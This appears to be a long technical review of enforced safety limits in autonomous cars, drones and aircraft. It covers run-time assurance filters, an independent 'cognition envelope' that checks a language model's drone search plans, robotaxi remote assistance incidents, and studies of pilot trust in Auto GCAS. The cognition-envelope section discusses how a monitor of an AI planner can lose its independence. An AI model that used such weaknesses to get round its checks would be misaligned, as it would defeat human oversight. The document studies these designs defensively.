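Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_own is the rear car's minimum braking rate, and b_front is the front car's maximum braking rate. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the rear car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, it may cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s before it brakes. Braking at 4 m/s², it then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. If the rear car can guarantee braking of 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 36.75 metres and the safe gap to 22 metres.

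When the gap becomes too small, the car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. During the response time, it may do anything within its acceleration limit. After that it must brake at the guaranteed rate or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. They prove by induction that a car which always does this will not hit the car in front. Each episode starts from a safe gap and ends, without a collision, with either a safe gap or the car at a standstill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a formal verification of the model, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane.

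The proof applies only if the numbers in it are correct. The next table shows what happens to a car that keeps the 40.4-metre gap when one assumption is wrong.

| What actually happens | Gap needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m | 5 m |
| The rear car manages only 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 58.8 m | 18 m |
| The front car stops dead, for example against a lorry | 65.4 m | 25 m |

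More pessimistic assumptions would cover these cases but would reduce traffic flow. If the rule assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, an automated car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the assumed values, which they say could differ between robotic and human drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

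The safe distance is partly a matter of policy, since gaps of 22 and 40 metres are both provably safe at 20 m/s under different assumptions about the car's own brakes. If a manufacturer tells a driver that the car's following distance is proven safe, the driver must also know those assumptions to judge when to take over.

### Limits on decisions

A drone can stay within its limits on speed and distance and still fly to the wrong place. This matters more when the drone's plans come from a large language model, which is software that is trained on huge amounts of text and can produce plausible but false conclusions. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *cognition envelope*, a check that compares each plan with outside evidence before the drone may carry it out. The check has to be independent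 of the language model, because a model that reviews its own plan may repeat the original mistake.

In their example, a drone searching for a missing person photographs an object, such as a pair of broken glasses. An OpenAI GPT-4 model describes the object, judges whether it is relevant and proposes areas to search next. It then decides whether to send this drone, send another or have an operator review the plan.

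The envelope scores each proposed area on a probability map that works without the language model. For each part of the map, it multiplies two quantities. One measures whether a person could have walked there in the time available, given the slopes, rivers and ground cover. The other measures how strongly features such as trails and shorelines tend to attract lost people. A simpler check covers the flying time and battery power the search would use.

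The map check uses the area's rank among all areas and its probability relative to the most likely area. Both are necessary because an area could rank fifth out of a hundred and still be only a tenth as likely as the first. The system accepts a plan that does well on both measures, sends the operator any other plan that reaches a lower threshold on at least one, and rejects the rest. When the probability is spread thinly over the map, the thresholds fall and more plans go to the operator.

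Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tested the system on ten simulated missions in five real regions. Half of the missions started from a documented search. The tests included blurred photographs, irrelevant objects, weather changes and clues far from where the person was last seen. The design has 350 tests, but the reported results add up to 360. The language model correctly dismissed all ten irrelevant objects and recognised 47 of 50 relevant ones. Its mistakes included missing the significance of campfire smoke.

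The table shows how the probability check judged the resulting plans before the clue itself had altered the map. Percentages are rounded.

| Location of the clue | Accepted | Sent to operator | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the likely search area (240 tests) | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Probably outside it (120 tests) | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The check clearly responds to distance, but the test does not show that its decisions were right. A mitten matching the missing child's is evidence that the child went where it was found, even if the place is unlikely, so rejecting a search there could be a serious mistake. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues did not classify the plans as good or bad, so they could not calculate the envelope's hit rate or correct rejection rate.

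They recommend updating the map with the clue before checking the plan, which raised the acceptance rate for both groups but also makes the check less independent. The update happens when the language model rates the clue as at least moderately relevant, so if the model mistakes a stranger's hat for the missing person's, the map will shift towards the hat and the envelope will be more likely to approve the search. The test provides no estimate of how often this happens, because the model never accepted an irrelevant object.

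The check took between 3 seconds and a minute on average, depending on the size of the region. That is fast enough for choosing where to search but far too slow for avoiding a tree, so a drone would still need limits on its motion. Operator workload is also a concern, since 43% of the plans based on nearby clues needed a review.

### Operating conditions, standards and rules

Each of these limits holds only under certain conditions. The *operational design domain* of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions for which its makers designed it, such as motorways in daylight without snow. It limits where and when the vehicle operates so that the assumptions behind the other limits hold. For example, a following distance calculated for braking at 4 m/s² is invalid on ice. The manufacturer can either use a lower braking value for ice or exclude icy roads from the domain.

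The operational design domain is harder to enforce than a geofence because it includes conditions the vehicle does not control, such as weather. A drone can avoid crossing a fixed line if it brakes early enough, but a car can drive into a snow shower that nobody forecast. Its sensors first have to detect the change, and the car then needs a safe way to stop or hand over control.

Technical standards describe how to set limits but often leave the values open. ASTM International's F3269 covers run time assurance for aircraft. The 2017 version was for unmanned aircraft and used the Simplex approach. The title of the 2021 version covers aircraft systems in general, and Hobbs and colleagues say this version allows other designs for the filter. Borghoff and colleagues cite F3269 as the way run time assurance has entered drone practice. For cars, IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the assumptions about other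 road users that a safety model has to account for, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but does not set values for them. Such standards are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

Some regulations set numerical limits. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane automatically, specifies a minimum following distance that depends on speed. The European Union's 2019 drone rules limit flights in their lowest-risk category to 120 metres above the ground. They also require several classes of drone to warn the pilot when they may breach an airspace limit. A warning is much weaker than run time assurance because it works only if the pilot reacts in time.

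### How limits fail

Borghoff and colleagues' simulation produced a collision even though every drone had a working safety board. A fault in the software that assigned tasks sent two drones to the same target. Each drone measured its distance to obstacles with a single forward-pointing laser beam, but they approached each other from above, below and the side, so neither board detected an obstacle or intervened. After the impact, a limit on tilt triggered correctly, but the only response available was to hold position, which a drone that has flipped over cannot do.

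The same simulation shows how easily a limit can rest on a wrong assumption about the vehicle. The default rule stopped a vehicle when an obstacle came within 1.5 metres. A drone approaching at 5 m/s travelled about 4 metres further before it stopped, so the default would have triggered too late to prevent a collision. The researchers therefore raised the threshold to 10 metres for the drones, although the rule worked as specified at both distances.

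Engineers can reduce the risk of bad sensor data by checking that readings arrive on time and have plausible values, but someone still has to decide what the vehicle should do if a check fails. In an early version of Borghoff and colleagues' system, two parts of the software used different clocks, so every sensor reading appeared to be out of date. The safety boards therefore blocked every command, which kept the vehicles within their limits by preventing them from moving.

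Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. If a separate mechanism enforces each limit, the system can deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, but the aircraft may cross the geofence as it climbs. A single mechanism that considers both limits might find a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate mechanisms are easier to verify because each can be checked on its own, but the logic that chooses between them remains difficult to verify.

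Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues word their driving rules to avoid some conflicts between them. A car calculates the highest acceleration the rules allow for each nearby vehicle and stays within the lowest of these limits. This lets it satisfy all the limits when following other vehicles, because each vehicle ahead sets only an upper limit. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

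Even limits that work together can leave a vehicle stuck. For example, a drone might need to reach a customer directly behind a circular no-fly zone. Its planner commands it to fly straight ahead, and the filter substitutes the safe command closest to the planner's. As the drone nears the zone, that command is to slow down, and the drone ends up hovering at the edge. Flying around the zone would be safe but would require a much larger change to the planner's command. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses this kind of unwanted resting point, along with endless loops and paths that never settle. A planner that accounts for the no-fly zone can avoid the problem by choosing a route around it.

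Caution can have a similar effect in traffic. At 72 km/h, an automated car that keeps a two-second gap leaves 40 metres in front of it, and other drivers may well move into that space. Each time one does, the automated car has to slow down to restore the gap. Drivers behind may then take risks to get past, and the following-distance rule does not account for those risks.

### What a limit tells the operator

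A limit rules out some behaviour, but knowing it may help the operator very little in predicting what the vehicle will do next. Suppose the delivery drone has to stay inside a large permitted area and is a kilometre from the nearest edge. At 10 m/s, it can be anywhere within 300 metres half a minute later. That whole circle lies inside the permitted area, so knowing the limit does not help the operator predict where the drone will go in that time. If the drone's planner picks from five headings, all five are still possible. Close to the edge, the limit is more informative because it might rule out two of them.

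The operator could predict the drone much better if it had to stay within 25 metres of a planned route. But the safety mechanism would then stop the planner from taking it around a storm. Tighter limits make an autonomous vehicle's next action easier to predict by leaving it fewer options, but this also makes it less able to deal with unforeseen events.

A fairly wide limit can still be useful if it guarantees what the operator needs to know. In Trujillo's experiment, the low-deviation limit was enough on its own to guarantee that the drone would arrive, but the slightly wider limits were not. A geofence around the town is enough for an operator worried about flights over houses, but an operator who has to coordinate the drone with a helicopter needs to know its route.

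Enforcement can also surprise the operator. An operator who has learned how the planner usually behaves may see the drone brake hard in open air, 17 metres from a fence that exists only in software. With a gradual filter, the drone would start slowing at 37 metres, which could look like a loss of power. The operator can interpret either event correctly only if the display shows where the fence is and whether the planner or the safety mechanism is in control.

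## What a vehicle does when no permitted action fits the situation

Run-time assurance depends on a fallback that is always available, such as braking to a hover. The fallback keeps the vehicle within its limits, but it rarely completes the trip and often cannot last. A hovering drone drains its battery, and a car that stops in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it. Engineers therefore have to plan what the vehicle does next and when it should involve a person.

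### A drone with no link or no route

If a delivery drone loses its radio link, nobody can send it a command, so someone has to choose its response before the flight. Typically it waits a few seconds in case the link comes back. After that it can hold its position, continue the mission, return to base or land.

Returning to base works only if the drone has enough battery for the distance and the wind. Suppose the drone is 4 km from base, flies at 10 m/s and has 9 minutes of battery left. In still air it gets home in 6.7 minutes. Against a headwind of 4 m/s it would need 11.1 minutes, so it comes down about 760 metres short. Landing immediately avoids this, but there may be a road or a lake below. A better plan is to give the drone several pre-checked landing sites and have it calculate which ones it can still reach.

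The better plan is also harder to predict, and the operator has lost both the display and the controls. The operator can tell air traffic control where the drone is heading if it always returns by the same route, but can only guess if it picks one of six landing sites according to the wind. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can transmit the code 7400 to show controllers that it has lost its link, but the code does not indicate where the drone is going.

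The operator can still help when a drone's route is blocked. If a storm blocks the way north and the geofence around a town blocks the way south, the drone can hover and request help from the operator. The operator may see on the weather radar that the storm will pass in five minutes, or may have the authority to let the drone cross a corner of the town. Allowing the crossing changes the drone's limits, so a safety proof based on the old limits no longer covers the flight.

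### A driverless car in an unfamiliar scene

An automated car that cannot continue tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that reduces the risk of a crash. This is usually a stop, preferably off the road. Some cars first prompt the driver to take over, but a driverless car has to stop by itself or get help from a remote assistant.

Seven US companies described their remote assistance in early 2026, in letters to Senator Edward Markey. Motional's letter sets out the sequence for a car that meets unusual traffic controls near a pick-up point:

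1. The car stops and sends the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan.
2. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage.
3. The car checks its surroundings again and moves only if the path is clear.
4. If this fails, the car stays stopped in a minimal risk condition, and Motional may send staff to it.

Designers keep a person involved because people can deal with situations that nobody planned for. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, cite an analysis of major aviation incidents that pilots kept from becoming catastrophes. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. A remote assistant has a harder job than those pilots, who were aboard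 and had been following the flight. The assistant joins in the middle of a problem and often has only seconds to understand it.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle over a data link, whereas a remote assistant supplies information or advice and the vehicle's software carries out the manoeuvre. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, follows a 2023 industry definition under which an assistant cannot perform any part of the real-time driving.

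The letters show that companies draw the line in slightly different places.

| Company | What an assistant may do | Direct control of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | None |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | None |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None |
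| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | A tool to prompt a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, so far used only in training |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | None |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, or nudge the car forwards or backwards | Remote driving at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

May Mobility's assistants, like the operator who lets the drone cross the town, can approve behaviour that the vehicle is not allowed to choose by itself. The company's software must still validate each suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it.

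The information assistants see also varies between companies. Zoox's tool shows what the car detects and its planned actions. Motional's assistants see the car's proposed plan and the view from its outside cameras, but not the cabin. Both are intent displays, and assistants who use them need calibrated trust just as drone supervisors do. If nearly all of the car's proposals are good, an assistant may start approving them out of habit. Motional and Waymo both measure how quickly assistants deal with requests, which could encourage this habit. Waymo also measures correctness, however, and withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake.

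The companies all claim that their software would refuse dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on their replies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, disputes this with a case from the National Transportation Safety Board. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. A car can check a suggested path for cyclists, but it has much less to check an answer against when it sent the question because its own software could not interpret the scene.

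The report from Markey's office also raises concerns about delay on the data link. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's were 150 for assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. Such delays matter a great deal in remote driving, but in remote assistance they are small compared with the time a person takes to look at the scene and answer. Waymo puts that time, including the link delay, at "a matter of seconds" on average. According to the letter, the car usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives.

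All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Motional came closest, reporting that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. The total number of remote interactions could still have gone up or down.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

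Pulling over was one of the car's prescribed responses to a collision, intended to get it out of traffic. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that November, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, as specified for that type of collision, when it should have stayed where it was. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view, but the software did not identify them as part of a person.

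The dragging was over within seconds, so remote staff had no chance to prevent it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported to Cruise's board in January 2024 that the first video clips to reach the remote assistance centre showed the impact but not the car pulling over afterwards. Staff had learned of the dragging by the next morning, yet Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left it out. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.

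Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that a car would stay stationary after a collision like this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

If cars had to stay put after every collision, one that had only lost a wing mirror would block a fast road. Waymo's cars still pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an assistant has confirmed it. That is reasonable as long as the car can reliably detect a person trapped underneath.

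### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, knocking out many traffic signals and leaving Waymo's cars waiting for permission to move. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. In some cases a car also asks an assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

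Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars sent requests faster than assistants could answer them.

The filing gives the following timeline:

- Around noon, Waymo detected the first signal failures, and its cars had no notable problems with them.
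- At about 3 PM, it began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 PM, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down.
- At about 5:55 PM, it suspended the service.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of almost two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count also includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

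The city's account is more serious. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the emergency, fire and police departments, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency believes its staff under-reported incidents because they had more urgent work.

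The backlog cannot explain every incident. At about 2:20 PM, well before the surge in requests, firefighters had to move a Waymo car that was blocking their way to the burning substation. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars already on the road still have to reach a depot or a parking place after new bookings stop, in some cases through more dark junctions.

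Waymo had known about failed signals for five hours before the surge, but it appears to have had no automatic warning that requests about them were increasing rapidly. An assistant who confirms one junction at a time can easily miss that the whole district has lost power. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but it would not say how many staff it had added or commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software.

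Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. But the software contributed, because it determined how often the cars needed confirmation and made them wait for it without a time limit. A car that loses its connection can look for a place to pull over, but a car waiting in a long queue for confirmation is still connected. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues for judging whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together, a standard that fits this case better.

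Reducing confirmations should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check. Whether that is safe depends on how often assistants had been correcting the cars, which Waymo has not published.

### When many vehicles need help at once

A company can share a few assistants among many cars as long as the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once. The following numbers are invented and not an estimate for Waymo.

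Suppose ten assistants serve 800 cars and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one request every 100 minutes, which makes 8 a minute, and cars hardly ever wait.

During a power cut, each car meets a dark signal every five minutes and requests confirmation at one in five of them. That is one request per car every 25 minutes, or 32 a minute for the fleet. The assistants fall behind by 12 requests in the first minute. The backlog then grows more slowly, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. After t minutes, the number of cars standing still is about

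300 × (1 − e^(−0.04t))

It levels off at 300 because the 500 cars still moving send exactly the 20 requests a minute that the assistants can handle.

| Minutes after the power cut | Cars standing still | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 210 | 10.5 minutes |
| 60 | 273 | 13.7 minutes |
| Eventually | 300 | 15 minutes |

If better information about the outage halves the requests to 16 a minute, the average wait drops from 15 minutes to about 6 seconds, assuming that requests arrive at random and vary in length. Doubling the number of assistants would also clear the queue, but the company would have to find ten more trained people within minutes. According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

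The situation on real streets is worse than in this calculation because stopped cars block each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have to release them in a particular order. That is difficult if each assistant deals with one car in isolation. The power cut also affected mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an assistant cannot help a car without a connection.

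Drones can fail together even when their fallback involves no human, and a test with a single drone would not reveal the problem. For example, radio interference might cut the links to 12 drones, causing all of them to return to a base with one landing pad. If they arrive together and each landing takes two minutes, the last drone has to wait 22 minutes. If each has 15 minutes of battery left, only eight can start landing before their batteries run out.

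### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The same arithmetic applies to a person who supervises several drones. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, one operator can in theory handle ten, with no time to spare. If a storm raises that to a minute every three minutes, the operator can handle only three. A limit based on calm weather would then leave seven drones unattended, so the limit must allow for the worst conditions in which the drones may fly, unless they can wait safely.

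Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Neogi and colleagues describe a mismatch in which one member of a team has authority to act while another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible person then has to monitor the other, which takes attention. A drone supervisor responsible for ten planners has ten such monitoring tasks, even when no drone is requesting help.

Part 107 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules bars a person from acting as remote pilot of more than one small drone at a time, though the agency can waive this, as it has for light shows. In August 2025 it proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, a delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 active aircraft. This cap applies to the company's fleet, not to the number of drones that one person watches.

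For driverless cars, Markey's office found no federal standards on remote assistance. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43, but it treats its ratios as confidential, and its assistants answer requests from a shared pool. A 2024 California law covers calls from emergency crews rather than requests from vehicles. From July 2026, companies must let those crews reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. The San Francisco agencies also want emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and that city staff can test in exercises. An exercise with hundreds of simultaneous requests would reveal a shortage of assistants that a test of a single car would miss.

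## Whether operators trust vehicles with enforced limits

Researchers have been able to study pilots' trust in an enforced limit outside the laboratory because the US Air Force has used one on its F-16s since late 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. It works like run time assurance, except that it overrides a pilot instead of an automated controller.

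Engineers designed Auto GCAS to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground when they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, cites Air Force statistics on its web page *Auto GCAS* that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, reports that the crash rate stayed the same after the military added many ground warning systems. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and pilots tend to switch off a system that warns them too often.

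### When Auto GCAS takes control

The system repeats these steps throughout a flight:

1. It locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the ground near that path.
4. It compares the path with the profile, allowing for the height the aircraft would lose in a recovery.
5. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at 5 G, five times the force of gravity.

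The difficult choice was how late the automatic recovery should begin. In 1997, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Engineers concluded from these flights that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. Pilots considered anything earlier a *nuisance activation*, an intervention they did not need.

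Earlier projects had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, which works badly. An F-16 flying at 200 m/s over flat ground in a 30-degree dive loses about 135 metres in a 5-G pull-up, ignoring the time it takes to roll level and build up the force. It descends another 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the recovery has to begin between 285 and 135 metres above the ground. In a 5-degree descent at the same speed, the aircraft needs only 4 metres to pull up and descends 26 metres in 1.5 seconds. A system that always acted at 285 metres would interrupt this descent about 16 seconds before the last chance to recover.

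The 1.5 seconds also have to cover errors in the map, the sensors and the model of the aircraft. If these errors were larger, engineers would have to accept either some nuisance activations or some crashes. They would accept some crashes, because their design principles, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a recovery based on bad data could cause a crash, and because pilots can switch off a system that impedes them, after which it can't prevent any crashes.

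Pilots also have a simple intent display. Two chevrons on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, move towards each other as a takeover approaches and meet when it is due.

### What F-16 pilots reported

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) is a case study of Auto GCAS based on a survey of experimental test pilots and interviews with 15 of them, each lasting 20 to 60 minutes. The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also cited its reliability, the chevrons that helped them anticipate a takeover, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training.

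These pilots had seen the system work many times. Air Combat Command reports that the test programme completed in 2010 recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If each recovery counts as an independent trial, the true failure rate under those test conditions is very likely below 0.2%. The system's design target, to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, is a different measure because it also depends on which situations the system covers.

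Operational pilots have much less direct experience. In an online survey of 142 Air Force fighter pilots, only about 12% reported that the system had ever activated on them. The rest must have based their trust on training, colleagues, uneventful flights and their own attitude to automation. The survey linked trust to characteristics of the pilot, knowledge of the system and the situation, much like the three layers that Hoff and Bashir described. But a single survey cannot show whether learning about the system leads pilots to trust it, or whether pilots who already trust it take more interest in learning about it.

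*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) concludes, from interviews with F-16 pilots during the study's first year, that pilots generally received Auto-GCAS well and trusted it appropriately. Pilots began with what the researchers call a healthy scepticism, and reports of lives saved helped to persuade them. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware, which protects trust in the software. Blaming the hardware is reasonable if a sensor was at fault but would be a mistake if the software had a flaw.

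The pilots also said that an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation, which surprised the researchers. If pilots had been ashamed of needing a rescue, some might have preferred to fly with the system off.

Stories of saves spread partly through official events. Air Force Reserve Command describes how a rescued trainee and his instructor visited the testers at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They met in an auditorium named after a test pilot who died in 2001 in the kind of crash that Auto GCAS prevents. Such a story is good evidence that the system can work, but pilots cannot learn from it where the system would fail. Lyons and colleagues recommend letting users experience the system in action, and a training flight could include cases near the edge of its coverage.

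Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the chevrons to judge how close they can get to the ground, and fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them. Ho and colleagues found some support for this concern in interviews, which indicated that the chevrons could change how pilots fly on operations. Interviews cannot establish whether they did. Comparing flight recordings from before and after the system was introduced would be a better test.

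### Counting saves

AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, credited Auto GCAS with saving 10 F-16s and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's undated page gives the highest count available, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The current figure may well be higher. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the system as still in use and being expanded and upgraded, but gives no new total.

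Deciding what counts as a save requires a judgement about what the pilot would have done without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves for the F-22, another fighter with a version of the system, while Lockheed Martin counted one. The Safety Center also told Popular Science about two pilots who lost consciousness, woke during the automatic pull-up and helped complete it. The Center credited the system with both saves because the pilots alone would have reacted too late.

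The same judgement determines whether an activation counts as a save or a nuisance. A pilot who was about to pull up anyway may find the takeover annoying, while an investigator who sees the recording may consider it a rescue. The number of saves alone does not give a hit rate, which also requires the number of crashes that the system should have prevented but did not.

### Tests in light aircraft

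The FAA has sponsored two studies of a similar system for small private aircraft. Both used software that NASA had developed from the military work.

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, report on 53 test flights totalling 61.3 hours. The software controlled a commercial autopilot and throttle, and avoided the ground when the testers recreated real accidents. Nuisance activations were infrequent, but the tests revealed critical deficiencies in the software. A light aircraft's autopilot usually pulls less than 2 G, so it may have to start a recovery earlier than an F-16 would. The test results suggest designers can offset this by letting the software choose from several escape routes, such as a turn away from a hill.

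In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 situations, and the system prevented a crash in 98.5% of them. They then replayed more than 3,000 hours of recorded data from over 8,000 ordinary flights to see when it would have intervened. In over 30% of the flights, it would have taken control unnecessarily at least once, especially near airports. For example, it would have intervened during a touch-and-go, in which a pilot practises by landing and immediately taking off again.

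The protection rate resembles the F-16 system's design target, but the nuisance rate is so high that pilots would almost certainly switch the system off. At the rate in the replay, 100,000 flight hours would include roughly 80,000 flights with an unnecessary takeover. American private aviation had a baseline of about one fatal accident of any kind in that many hours.

The two studies seem to disagree about nuisance activations. At the replay's rate, about 16 of the 53 test flights should have had one, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The settings and software version may have differed, and test flights do not have the same mix of landings and training exercises as everyday flying. Some activations in the replay also came from errors in the recorded altitude. Hook and colleagues conclude that their version needs further tuning. Neither result measures pilots' trust, but the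 F-16 studies suggest that trust will depend largely on the nuisance rate.

### Working with an AI pilot

Auto GCAS monitors a human pilot, but in a flight simulator study at Georgia Tech, the software monitored an AI pilot while a person aboard played an intelligence analyst. The analyst had to identify ships off a coast while keeping the aircraft out of weapons range of hostile ones. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues analysed data from 27 participants, 22 of whom had no flying experience.

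Each participant completed eight scenarios in a balanced order, using each of the AI pilot's four modes once with 10 slow ships and once with 20 faster ships. In the basic mode, the AI pilot flew a fixed search pattern and the analyst had to steer it around danger by clicking on new waypoints. In collision avoidance mode, it planned its own way around hostile ships and marked the route with green dots, while control barrier functions kept it out of weapons range.

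Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues' *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* gives more results from what appears to be the same experiment. With 20 ships, collision avoidance reduced damage to the aircraft but made missions longer. It also made results more uniform. On a combined score for damage and time, from 0 to 1, the scores of the middle half of participants spanned 0.163 with the basic mode and 0.057 with collision avoidance.

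Participants seemed to know less about their surroundings with collision avoidance on. After the busy scenarios, 19 people (70.3%) correctly answered a question about the situation in the basic mode, compared with 12 (44.4%) with collision avoidance (p = 0.014). Each scenario had only one question, and the questions differed. For example, one in the basic mode was about how many red ships had appeared, while one with collision avoidance was about which quarter of the area had the fewest ships. Some of the gap could therefore come from a harder question. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control screen just as much in either mode, so they had not simply stopped watching.

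The filter sometimes failed when there were many ships, which was also when the analyst was busiest. It had to find a command that satisfied the limits for every ship at once, and when the ships' weapons ranges overlapped, there might be no such command. The AI pilot then flew on into danger without a warning. Participants who did not notice and take over suffered damage, and these failures caused at least five unusually high damage scores.

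The experiment provides little evidence of how much the filter changed trust. Participants completed the trust questionnaire only once, after all eight scenarios, so there is no separate score for each mode. In the final interviews, participants said the protection gave them much more trust in the AI pilot, and those who had seen it fail said they trusted it less afterwards.

Agbeyibor and colleagues interpret this drop as better calibration. This has some support, since most participants said at the end that they would trust the AI pilot with general navigation but not with precise flying near enemy ships, where it failed. However, some participants had left it in control there during the task, so their stated trust did not match how they had relied on it.

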